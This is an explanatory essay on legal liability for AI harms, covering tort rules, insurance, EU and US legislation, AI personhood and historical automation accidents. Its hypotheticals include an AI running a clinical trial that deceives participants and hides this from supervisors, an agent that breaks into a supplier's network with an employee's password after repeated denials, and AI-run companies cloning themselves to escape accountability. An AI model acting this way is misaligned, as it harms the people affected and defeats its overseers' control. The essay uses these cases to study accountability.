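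The liability rule can also affect whether the company runs the fleet at all. Suppose the robots bring in $60,000 a year before the cost of accidents and sensors. Under negligence, the company spends $30,000 on the sensor and keeps $30,000. Under strict liability, it also has to pay for the remaining $50,000 of harm, so it loses $20,000 a year and closes the fleet. If the robots have no other benefits, the fleet should close, because it does more harm than good. Strict liability also rewards the company for inventing a new safeguard, whereas a court applying negligence would hardly fault it for lacking one that nobody had thought of yet.

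All this assumes the company can pay. If it has only $2 million to lose, an accident costs it $2 million, however badly people are hurt. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year without the sensor and $10,000 with it. It will not spend $30,000 on a sensor that saves it $10,000.

The table shows what a company of each size can expect to spend each year on the sensor and on damages, assuming a court would always notice a missing sensor.

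| Company's assets | No sensor, either rule | Sensor, negligence | Sensor, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | $100,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| $5 million | $50,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

A company with $5 million buys the sensor under negligence but not under strict liability. Under negligence, the sensor frees it from liability, while under strict liability it must pay out everything it has if an accident happens, even with the sensor. Strict liability can therefore make a company with middling assets less careful than negligence would, which supporters of strict liability rarely mention. Negligence loses this advantage if the court cannot tell whether the company took care, as may well happen with opaque software.

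### Compulsory insurance

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, cites strong evidence of this problem in environmental law. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), many of the AI systems that give legal help come from early-stage companies with little money, whose terms of service often also limit what a customer could claim.

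The usual remedy is to make insurance compulsory. If the fleet's owner must insure against the whole $10 million, a fair premium is $100,000 a year without the sensor and $50,000 with it. The $30,000 sensor then cuts the premium by $50,000 a year, so it is worth buying even if the company has hardly any assets. Insurance has to be compulsory because a company with $2 million has little reason to buy cover for the other $8 million.

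The remedy works only if the insurer can tell whether the sensor is there. If the insurer charges every fleet the same, the owner has even less reason to be careful than before, because the insurer pays for the accident. An insurer can easily check a braking sensor, but checking whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions is much harder, and insurers have little experience on which to base a price.

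In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes that the amount of compulsory insurance should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get an affordable policy from an insurer nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. It would give insurers some of the power of a licensing agency, and a regulator would still have to decide how much harm each model might do.

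### Punitive damages for near misses

If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and after a worse catastrophe there might be no courts left. Weil concludes that the law has to charge companies for such risks before the catastrophe happens, when a system does some smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have done much worse.

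Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which Weil would divide among the participants as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

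The sum makes the company pay for the whole risk only if a near miss was practically certain to come before any catastrophe. If the chance of a near miss was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect in advance. Weil recognises the general problem in *Your AI Breaks It?*, explaining that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure, but that with only ten, those damages probably won't deter the worst risks.

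Weil worries most about systems that hide their faults until they can do great damage, but such systems would produce few near misses. Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law review article, he answers that punitive damages should depend on how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate that reduction too.

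It is fair to ask how a jury could arrive at 0.2%. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the danger when they decide how strict to be, and have to do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system's weaknesses. But a regulator can require a cheap precaution without putting a number on the risk, whereas a jury would have to choose between, say, $200 million and $2 billion.

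American law also normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. These are hard to prove, and strict liability is supposed to remove the need to prove them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement, but a constitutional limit is harder to avoid.

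### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the software comes inside a machine or on its own. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), a chart for privacy professionals, lists AI systems and software that customers use over the internet among the products the directive covers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

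A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's elevator could not avoid liability just by showing that the elevator had learned the dangerous behaviour on its own. Manufacturers also remain liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply necessary security updates, as long as they control the software.

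The changes to the rules of evidence may matter more. Suppose a driverless taxi that went on sale in 2027 hits a cyclist. The cyclist has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the manufacturer has the logs. If the cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the taxi was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

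If the manufacturer hands over everything and even the cyclist's experts cannot explain why the taxi swerved, the court may still presume a defect, a causal link or both. The cyclist first has to show that the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that the taxi was probably defective or probably caused the injury. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. The presumptions help most in cases where negligence is hard to prove because outsiders cannot inspect the system, even though something has clearly gone wrong inside it.

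Foreseeability still matters, however. Manufacturers can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. This defence is close to Matthias's excuse, but it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the particular maker knew. A developer therefore cannot rely on ignorance if a published test would have revealed the problem. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

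The directive protects only natural persons, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. If an AI agent broke into a business's network, the business would have to rely on other law.

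Member states had until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and at least one is running late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the consultation on Austria's draft had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so until Austria legislates, its courts have to apply the old statute, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can. Someone who loses out as a result may be able to claim against the Austrian state.

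### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for carelessness. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did. The proposal would have covered claims that product liability leaves out, including some by businesses. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to Law360's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*, this left the product rules as the main standard for the foreseeable future.

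Calls for legislation have since returned, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links them to recent incidents with AI agents. Some of these incidents happened during testing, before anyone had sold the system, so they could fall outside the product directive, which applies once a product is on the market or in service. The parties that usually support the Commission are divided, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", said a Green member of the European Parliament in defence of new rules.

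### Three American proposals

American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which exempted it from strict product liability, although some recent decisions have gone the other way. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want to settle the question by statute. Hawley compared AI with a defective toy car and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

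The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and allow anyone they harmed to sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or a dangerous defect. A system's design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that an unintended ability was not part of the design. Harm would include financial loss, which the European directive leaves out.

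The bill is less strict than it looks. Someone who claims a design was careless would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, and a developer would have to warn only of risks it knew about or should have foreseen. A developer would be liable for a defect that makes the system "unreasonably dangerous" even if it had taken all possible care, but the bill does not explain what counts as a defect. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, criticises this omission from the defendants' side. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, but Lanphear doubts that anyone can yet say what ordinarily happens with a large model. Lanphear thinks Congress is unlikely to pass the bill as written. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

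Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is stricter than a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, which would hold developers liable only if they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. If an AI agent broke into a supplier's network, the supplier could sue under Trahan's draft without having to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

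The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would classify developing and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous, as Weil recommends. Developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of damage to property or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage could add up over twelve months. As under California's section 1714.46, developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

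*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, defends a model bill by arguing that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Deployers, users and universities would be exempt from it, though not from other laws. Any frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model could be required to pay the victims in full and then recover a share from the others. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if somebody else had modified the model.

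That argument is sound, but it applies equally to the woman who lost her foot. Under the model bill, the victims of an AI model that killed 99 people in a year would still have to prove negligence or a defect, unless it also caused another kind of catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has a companion bill for less serious harm, but it bases liability on product defects, and courts would consider how well the developer tested the model and kept it under human control. The threshold also limits strict liability to the harms for which compensation is hardest to collect. The largest developers could probably pay for a billion dollars of damage, but not for every catastrophe the bill describes, and the bill does not require insurance.

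### The White House case for lawsuits

President Trump's administration has also endorsed liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

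Weil gives the best reasons for preferring liability to regulation. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge. Officials can make companies adopt established precautions but find it hard to make them invent better ones. A fixed rule may also be too strict for one system and too lax for another, whereas damages depend on the harm each system causes.

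These are arguments for strict liability, with compulsory insurance and larger punitive damages, but the administration is relying on existing law. In most cases, that law still requires proof of carelessness or of a defect, and it gives a company no reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay. The administration has not consistently favoured more liability. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework from earlier in 2026 under which Congress would avoid open-ended liability and developers would not be liable for other people's misuse of their models.

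The government has also found that it needs more than lawsuits. After Anthropic disclosed a breach involving its models, the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies on 9 October that they must disclose incidents immediately and put the harm right. Liability depends partly on rules like this, because people cannot sue over harm they don't know about.

### Innovation and small developers

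The most common objection to strict liability is that it would slow down useful technology. Weil replies that a company would hold back a product only if the harm it expected to pay for approached the benefits, and that it should hesitate in that case. But companies don't receive all the benefits of what they sell, which weakens this reply. Under strict liability, a company that sells a cheap cancer detector to remote clinics pays for every misdiagnosis but earns only a small part of what the early diagnoses are worth to patients. Weil proposes subsidies, grants and prizes to deal with this, which is a good answer if governments pay them.

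Strict liability can also discourage a business from replacing people with safer machines if it is liable for the people only when they are careless. Suppose human drivers would cause $200,000 of injuries a year, half of them through carelessness, and robots making the same deliveries would cause $100,000. The business would pay $100,000 for the drivers' carelessness or $100,000 for the robots under strict liability, so it would have no financial reason to switch. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same rule to both. Germany and France already make those responsible for ordinary cars pay for most injuries to pedestrians without proof of fault.

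Small developers have a different complaint, since a premium that a large company hardly notices could put them out of business. If the premium reflects the danger, a small developer that wants to pay less is asking its potential victims to subsidise it. But if insurers charge more only because a company is new and has no record, safe newcomers pay more than their risk justifies. The model bill avoids the problem by covering only companies that train very large models. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could have to pay in place of an insolvent developer, which would help victims but make businesses wary of buying from small suppliers.

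Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an alternative in which lawmakers protect companies from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. Companies that fear lawsuits may hide problems, so this protection could make their systems easier to inspect. Unless a fund compensates the victims, though, they have to cover their own losses.

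### Who would insure it?

Insurance is central to the case for strict liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from business policies because they find the risks too varied and obscure to price. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such fears are exaggerated or mistaken. Many existing policies cover harm by AI without mentioning it. Abraham and Sharkey expect specialised AI policies to grow as insurance against cyberattacks did, from a similarly small start to what is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

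The history of cyber insurance is encouraging for ordinary accidents, which happen often enough for insurers to learn what they cost, but it is less relevant to a catastrophe that has never happened. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability and made operators insure up to the cap. Weil rejects this model for AI because a company again has no reason to prevent harm beyond the cap. He thinks it suits nuclear power better, since regulators know how to make a reactor safe.

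Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many people already have insurance that pays their medical bills and part of their lost wages. If the robot company must insure the same losses, customers pay for them twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of deliveries. Strict liability could therefore leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, unless it prevents enough accidents to make up for the extra cost. *Law Proofing the Future* goes further and calls victims' own insurance the more efficient solution.

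How much this matters depends on the country and the victim. In some places a health insurer can recover its costs from whoever is liable, which reduces the duplication. Many people have no cover for lost earnings, and a pedestrian who has never ordered a delivery gains nothing from cheaper deliveries. Private insurance also gives the robot company no reason to fit the sensor. Geistfeld's argument is strongest where negligence law already makes companies take most worthwhile precautions and most people are well insured.

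### The user's share

A developer may reasonably object to paying for what its customers do. If a hospital switches off an alarm, or a business gives an AI agent passwords it doesn't need, much of the danger comes from the customer. If the developer always pays, customers have less reason to be careful. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who considers it unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

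The proposals divide the cost differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was before the court and could pay. This would protect a shop that used a chatbot as intended, but it might also protect a business that carelessly gave an agent far too much access, since that is neither a substantial change nor deliberate misuse. The model bill goes further and exempts deployers altogether, though victims could still sue them for negligence under other law.

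Both bills would also stop developers from using contracts to escape liability to victims. The model bill's drafters argue that developers now shift their legal risks to smaller businesses that cannot test or repair the underlying model. That argument is sound for design flaws, which only the developer can correct. But the customer decides which passwords to give the agent, and a developer that had to pay for every break-in could not easily stop customers from handing over too many.

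## The view that the machine itself could be held liable

A developer and its customer can each argue that the other should pay for what an AI agent did. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to pursue the AI as well as the company that made it. Courts already regularly order defendants that are not people, mostly companies, to pay damages.

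### Persons that are not people

In law, a person is anything that can have legal rights or duties. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the standard definition in 1909. Gray thought either rights or duties were enough. A legal person does not have to be alive or able to think. Companies, towns and ships already count, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017.

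The legal scholar Visa Kurki finds this definition too simple. Laws against cruelty arguably give dogs rights, yet no court treats a dog as a person. Kurki describes personhood as a bundle of separate powers, protections and burdens, such as making contracts, owning property and owing damages. A baby can own a house and sue through a guardian, but generally can't be liable for injuring someone. A legislature could do the reverse for a machine, giving it a duty to pay for damage but few rights.

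Suppose the delivery robot that caused the woman to lose her foot were a legal person of this limited kind. She would have to identify it to sue it, so it would need to be listed in a public register under a number that stayed the same when its software changed. It would also need its own money or an insurance policy, or she could not collect any damages she won. Somebody would have to receive the court papers, instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle. A company's directors do this for the company, and two guardians act for the Whanganui River, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

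Software is harder to identify than a robot, because thousands of copies of an agent may be running at once. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls something "addressable" if others can identify it, contact it and make it face consequences. It suggests that an agent's address could be an entry in a trusted authority's register or a cryptographic identity. Whoever ran the register would still have to decide whether a copy was the same person as the original.

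### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider new liability rules for robots. One option it listed was to treat the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Parliament could not make any of these options law unless the Commission proposed it.

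More than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of personhood would fit. If robots were persons in the way humans are, they would have a right to dignity and to pay. If they were persons in the way companies are, they would need humans behind them to direct and represent them. The argument about companies is weaker than the one about humans, since most robots do have humans behind them. But it is then hard to see why the robot should be liable when those humans could be.

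The Commission never proposed the new status. A group of experts it had appointed concluded in 2019 that existing persons, human or corporate, could take on the liability. They pointed out that a robot that owed damages would need its own funds, which would in effect cap what victims could recover, and that victims would then try to sue the people behind the robot anyway. In October 2020 the Parliament also gave up the idea, stating in a resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality.

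### An agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues have since made a better case for personhood, based on an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Suppose a man sets one up to run a small translation business. It finds customers, collects payment in cryptocurrency and rents computing power. His family knows nothing about it. Four years after his death, the agent seeks work so aggressively that it disables a hospital's booking system for a week.

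The hospital has nobody obvious to sue. The man's heirs divided up his estate long ago. Hundreds of volunteers wrote the code, many of them under false names. The hosting company only rented a server to a customer that always paid on time. All of them may have taken reasonable care. Yet the agent has $80,000 in its account, and it would be absurd to leave the money there while the hospital goes unpaid. If the agent were a legal person, the hospital could sue it and collect. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

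Proponents take the idea from maritime law. If a ship wrecks a pier and the ship's owner is hiding behind a chain of foreign companies, the pier's owner can sue the ship. The court has the ship arrested and, if nobody comes forward to pay the claim, sells it to pay for the damage. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that this procedure does not make the ship a person and only gives a court power over an object when it cannot reach the owner. American authorities have brought such cases against 422 casks of wine and a batch of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, without treating either as having legal duties.

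If Alexander and colleagues are right, the hospital may not need the agent to be a legal person. A legislature could let victims claim directly against an agent's money. American prosecutors already use a similar procedure to confiscate cryptocurrency, as in *United States v. 155 Virtual Currency Assets*, a 2020 case about funds allegedly linked to al-Qaeda. The hospital would need a version of that procedure that private claimants could use.

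Whether or not the agent is a legal person, the hospital has to find something to seize. That is easier with a ship, which is valuable and slow, than with an agent, whose code may be free to copy and whose money can leave the country in seconds. Registration would help, but an owner who doesn't tell his family about an agent probably won't register it either. The law could forbid hosting companies to run unregistered agents. It could also require every registered agent to have a living owner or a solvent company responsible for it, and to shut down when it no longer has one. These rules would make the situations that best justify personhood rare, but they would not apply to agents running in countries without them.

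### Fictional persons and legal identity

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The first is a fictional person, such as a company, which the law creates and can abolish. They put the Whanganui River in this category too, because they take the legal person to be an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, and no legislature could abolish the river itself. The second is a human being, who exists whatever the law says and whom the law only recognises. The United Nations calls this recognition "legal identity". It normally begins when officials register a birth, and it brings basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery.

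Alexander and colleagues accept that courts may be able to manage today's disputes while treating AI systems as objects. They lean towards legal identity for some advanced future systems, because people may want to marry companion robots or leave them money, and the law does not let anyone marry an object or leave it money. However, legal identity would be a poor way to compensate victims. A court can sell a ship or wind up a company to pay its debts, but it could hardly sell an AI system that had a right not to be enslaved, or delete one that had a right to life.

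Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both kinds. They argue that almost any right granted to AI would lead to more, until people had lost power to machines. Liability seems to require at least one right, since an agent has to own something before it can pay for anything, and an agent that can own property without limit could become very rich. But a legislature could restrict the agent's property to a locked deposit that only a court could spend, which would let it pay for a broken booking system without having a vote, a bank account or shares.

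### A shield for the people who profit

The best-known objection comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that the law could make a machine a legal person, but argue that people would use this to escape their own liability. The company that profits from a robot would leave the robot owing damages it had no money to pay.

People have benefited from legal persons in this way. In the 1980s more than twenty governments belonged to the International Tin Council, which bought and sold tin to keep the price steady. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and brokers. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not make the governments pay.

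Supporters of machine personhood reply that the law could refuse to register a machine without enough capital or insurance. This would answer the objection if the required amount covered the harm the machine might do. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. Carlton, the man behind the business, had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The state's highest court held that the company's lack of money did not by itself make Carlton personally liable. If legislators set the minimum for machines too low, or forget to raise it, it will protect the owner better than the victim.

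Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, may test the idea. In June 2026, a state committee proposed legislation to create a new entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC) (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). An AI agent would run it from day to day. The AIC could own property, sue and be sued in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Its only member would be one human or company. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* explains that this member would keep its protection from the AIC's debts only on certain conditions.

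PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* lists further safeguards. AICs would need a minimum amount of capital and would have to tell the people they dealt with that they were test entities. They could not do any banking. Officials could suspend them or ask a court to dissolve them, and the scheme would end after 30 months unless lawmakers extended it. The scheme was still a proposal in November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) explained how it would work. By then, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, had asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

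Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai helped draft the plan, defend it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) on the grounds that a legal form makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives victims something definite to claim against. That is true if the alternative is an agent that nobody can find. An ordinary small company already protects its owner's money from claims, but victims can usually also sue the manager or employee whose carelessness caused the harm, whereas an AIC may have no such person. The capital requirement would have to make up for this. Strangers like the hospital would need that capital most, because they never chose to deal with the AIC and so gain nothing from its disclosures.

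Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could avoid accountability by cloning themselves. Courts can often recover assets that a debtor has moved out of its creditors' reach. But an agent's main asset may be its skill, which a copy can use elsewhere while the original keeps the debts.

Roman law had a way to set money aside without creating a new legal person. A master could give a slave, who had no legal personality, a fund to trade with, called the *peculium*. *Operational Agency* describes how creditors could sue the master up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the master had ordered the transaction. A modern law could similarly make an agent's owner pay for any harm the agent did, up to the amount of a fixed deposit, and without limit if the owner had ordered the harmful act or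 been careless. The victim would get the same money as from an "electronic person", but the owner would be the one liable.

### The machine's conduct as evidence

*Operational Agency* proposes using AI systems' behaviour as evidence against people, without granting the systems personhood. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a team of smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user asked for nothing unlawful, and the developer can cite its product's lawful uses.

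Under the proposal, a court would examine how persistently the system pursued a result, what consequences it could predict, and what safety limits it had. The court would treat these as proxies for intent, foresight and reasonable care. It would then diagram how the developer, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems had influenced one another, and use the diagram to divide the blame among the humans and companies.

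The logs of the agent that breaks into a supplier's network might show that it was denied access forty times, that it then planned to use an employee's password, and that someone had switched off a setting that would have stopped it after the first denial. A court could find out who changed the setting and who ignored the alerts. This is good evidence of carelessness but much weaker evidence of intent, because the agent's persistence does not show that any human wanted it to break in. *Operational Agency* would also be of little help to the hospital if a full investigation found that everyone had been careful.

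### Could anyone punish a machine?

A company can owe damages without having done anything wrong, but punishment normally implies wrongdoing. Sparrow thought that only something that could suffer could be punished. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) instead treats punishment as a way to change incentives. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing those resources might keep it within the law even if it felt nothing. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let advanced systems own property and make contracts, partly so that the systems have something to lose.

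Companies feel nothing either, but fines still influence them, mainly because their managers and shareholders dislike losing money. AI Frontiers concedes that it is an open empirical question whether a legal threat would influence an AI agent in the same way. A developer that could make an agent respond reliably to fines could probably also train it to obey the law directly. Deterrence would therefore matter most for agents whose developers had failed to do this or had disappeared.

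Switching off a dangerous agent is easier to justify, but it isn't really punishment. Like recalling a car model with faulty brakes, it doesn't require proof of guilt. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch conclude in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that punishing an AI would not be incoherent, but that modest changes to the criminal and civil law for humans would deal with the harm better.

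Some victims might still want to see a court condemn the machine. English law did something similar for centuries. If an object caused a death, a jury could declare it a *deodand*, and the owner had to forfeit it or pay its value to the Crown. After a fatal train crash at Sonning in 1841, the jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks, which the railway company stood to pay. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and, in the same year, gave bereaved families a general right to sue whoever had wrongfully caused the death, which surely helped them more.

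### States that have barred AI personhood

Four American states have passed laws against AI personhood, and those in Idaho and Utah are stricter than the other two. Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2023) only changed the definition of "person" in the state's statutes to exclude AI, so Liebman does not count it as a ban. Tennessee took the same approach in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and also excluded algorithms, software and machines of any type.

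AI Frontiers counts all four as bans and found similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare that AI is not sentient. Oklahoma's bill had not passed as of April, the date of the last action recorded in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democratic representative in Kentucky announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

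Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, gives much the same reason as Bryson and her co-authors. He told reporters that if AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. But companies already could not do this, since no American court treats an AI as a person, and in Canada, Air Canada failed when it tried to shift responsibility onto its chatbot. AI Frontiers expects the laws mainly to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, and considers them premature because limited personhood might one day help to hold agents accountable.

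The bans do not make anyone liable for the harm, so a victim in Idaho still has to prove carelessness or a defect. California's section 1714.46 deals with the excuse more directly by forbidding defendants to use it. The bans also do not clearly apply to Delaware's plan, under which the legal person would be the company, not the agent that runs it. Idaho's law expressly protects the kinds of business entity that the state recognised before July 2022, so it is unclear how its courts would treat a new kind run by an AI.

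## Who was held to account when machines failed

No court has yet held a computer liable for an injury. When a machine hurts someone, people blame, sue or prosecute other people, and not always those who had the most control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems, along with the press coverage. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for such a system a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a passage that EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, reprints, she explains that a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system".

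Software controls most of a modern flight, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible for all of it, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about Elish's work, names the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver of an Uber test car as others held to account when machines failed.

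An operator is a crumple zone only if they had little control over what happened and took the blame anyway, so an operator who could easily have prevented the harm does not qualify. Four well-documented cases show how courts and investigators have treated operators and companies.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the energy. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

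Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the Therac-25. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent accidents. AECL left some of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years by adapting older code.

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed six radiation overdoses from lawsuits, letters and government files. A normal single dose is around 200 rads.

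| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, possibly twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in the 1987 accident | Needed skin grafts; left with a minor disability |
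| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Became partly paralysed and died of complications after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications |

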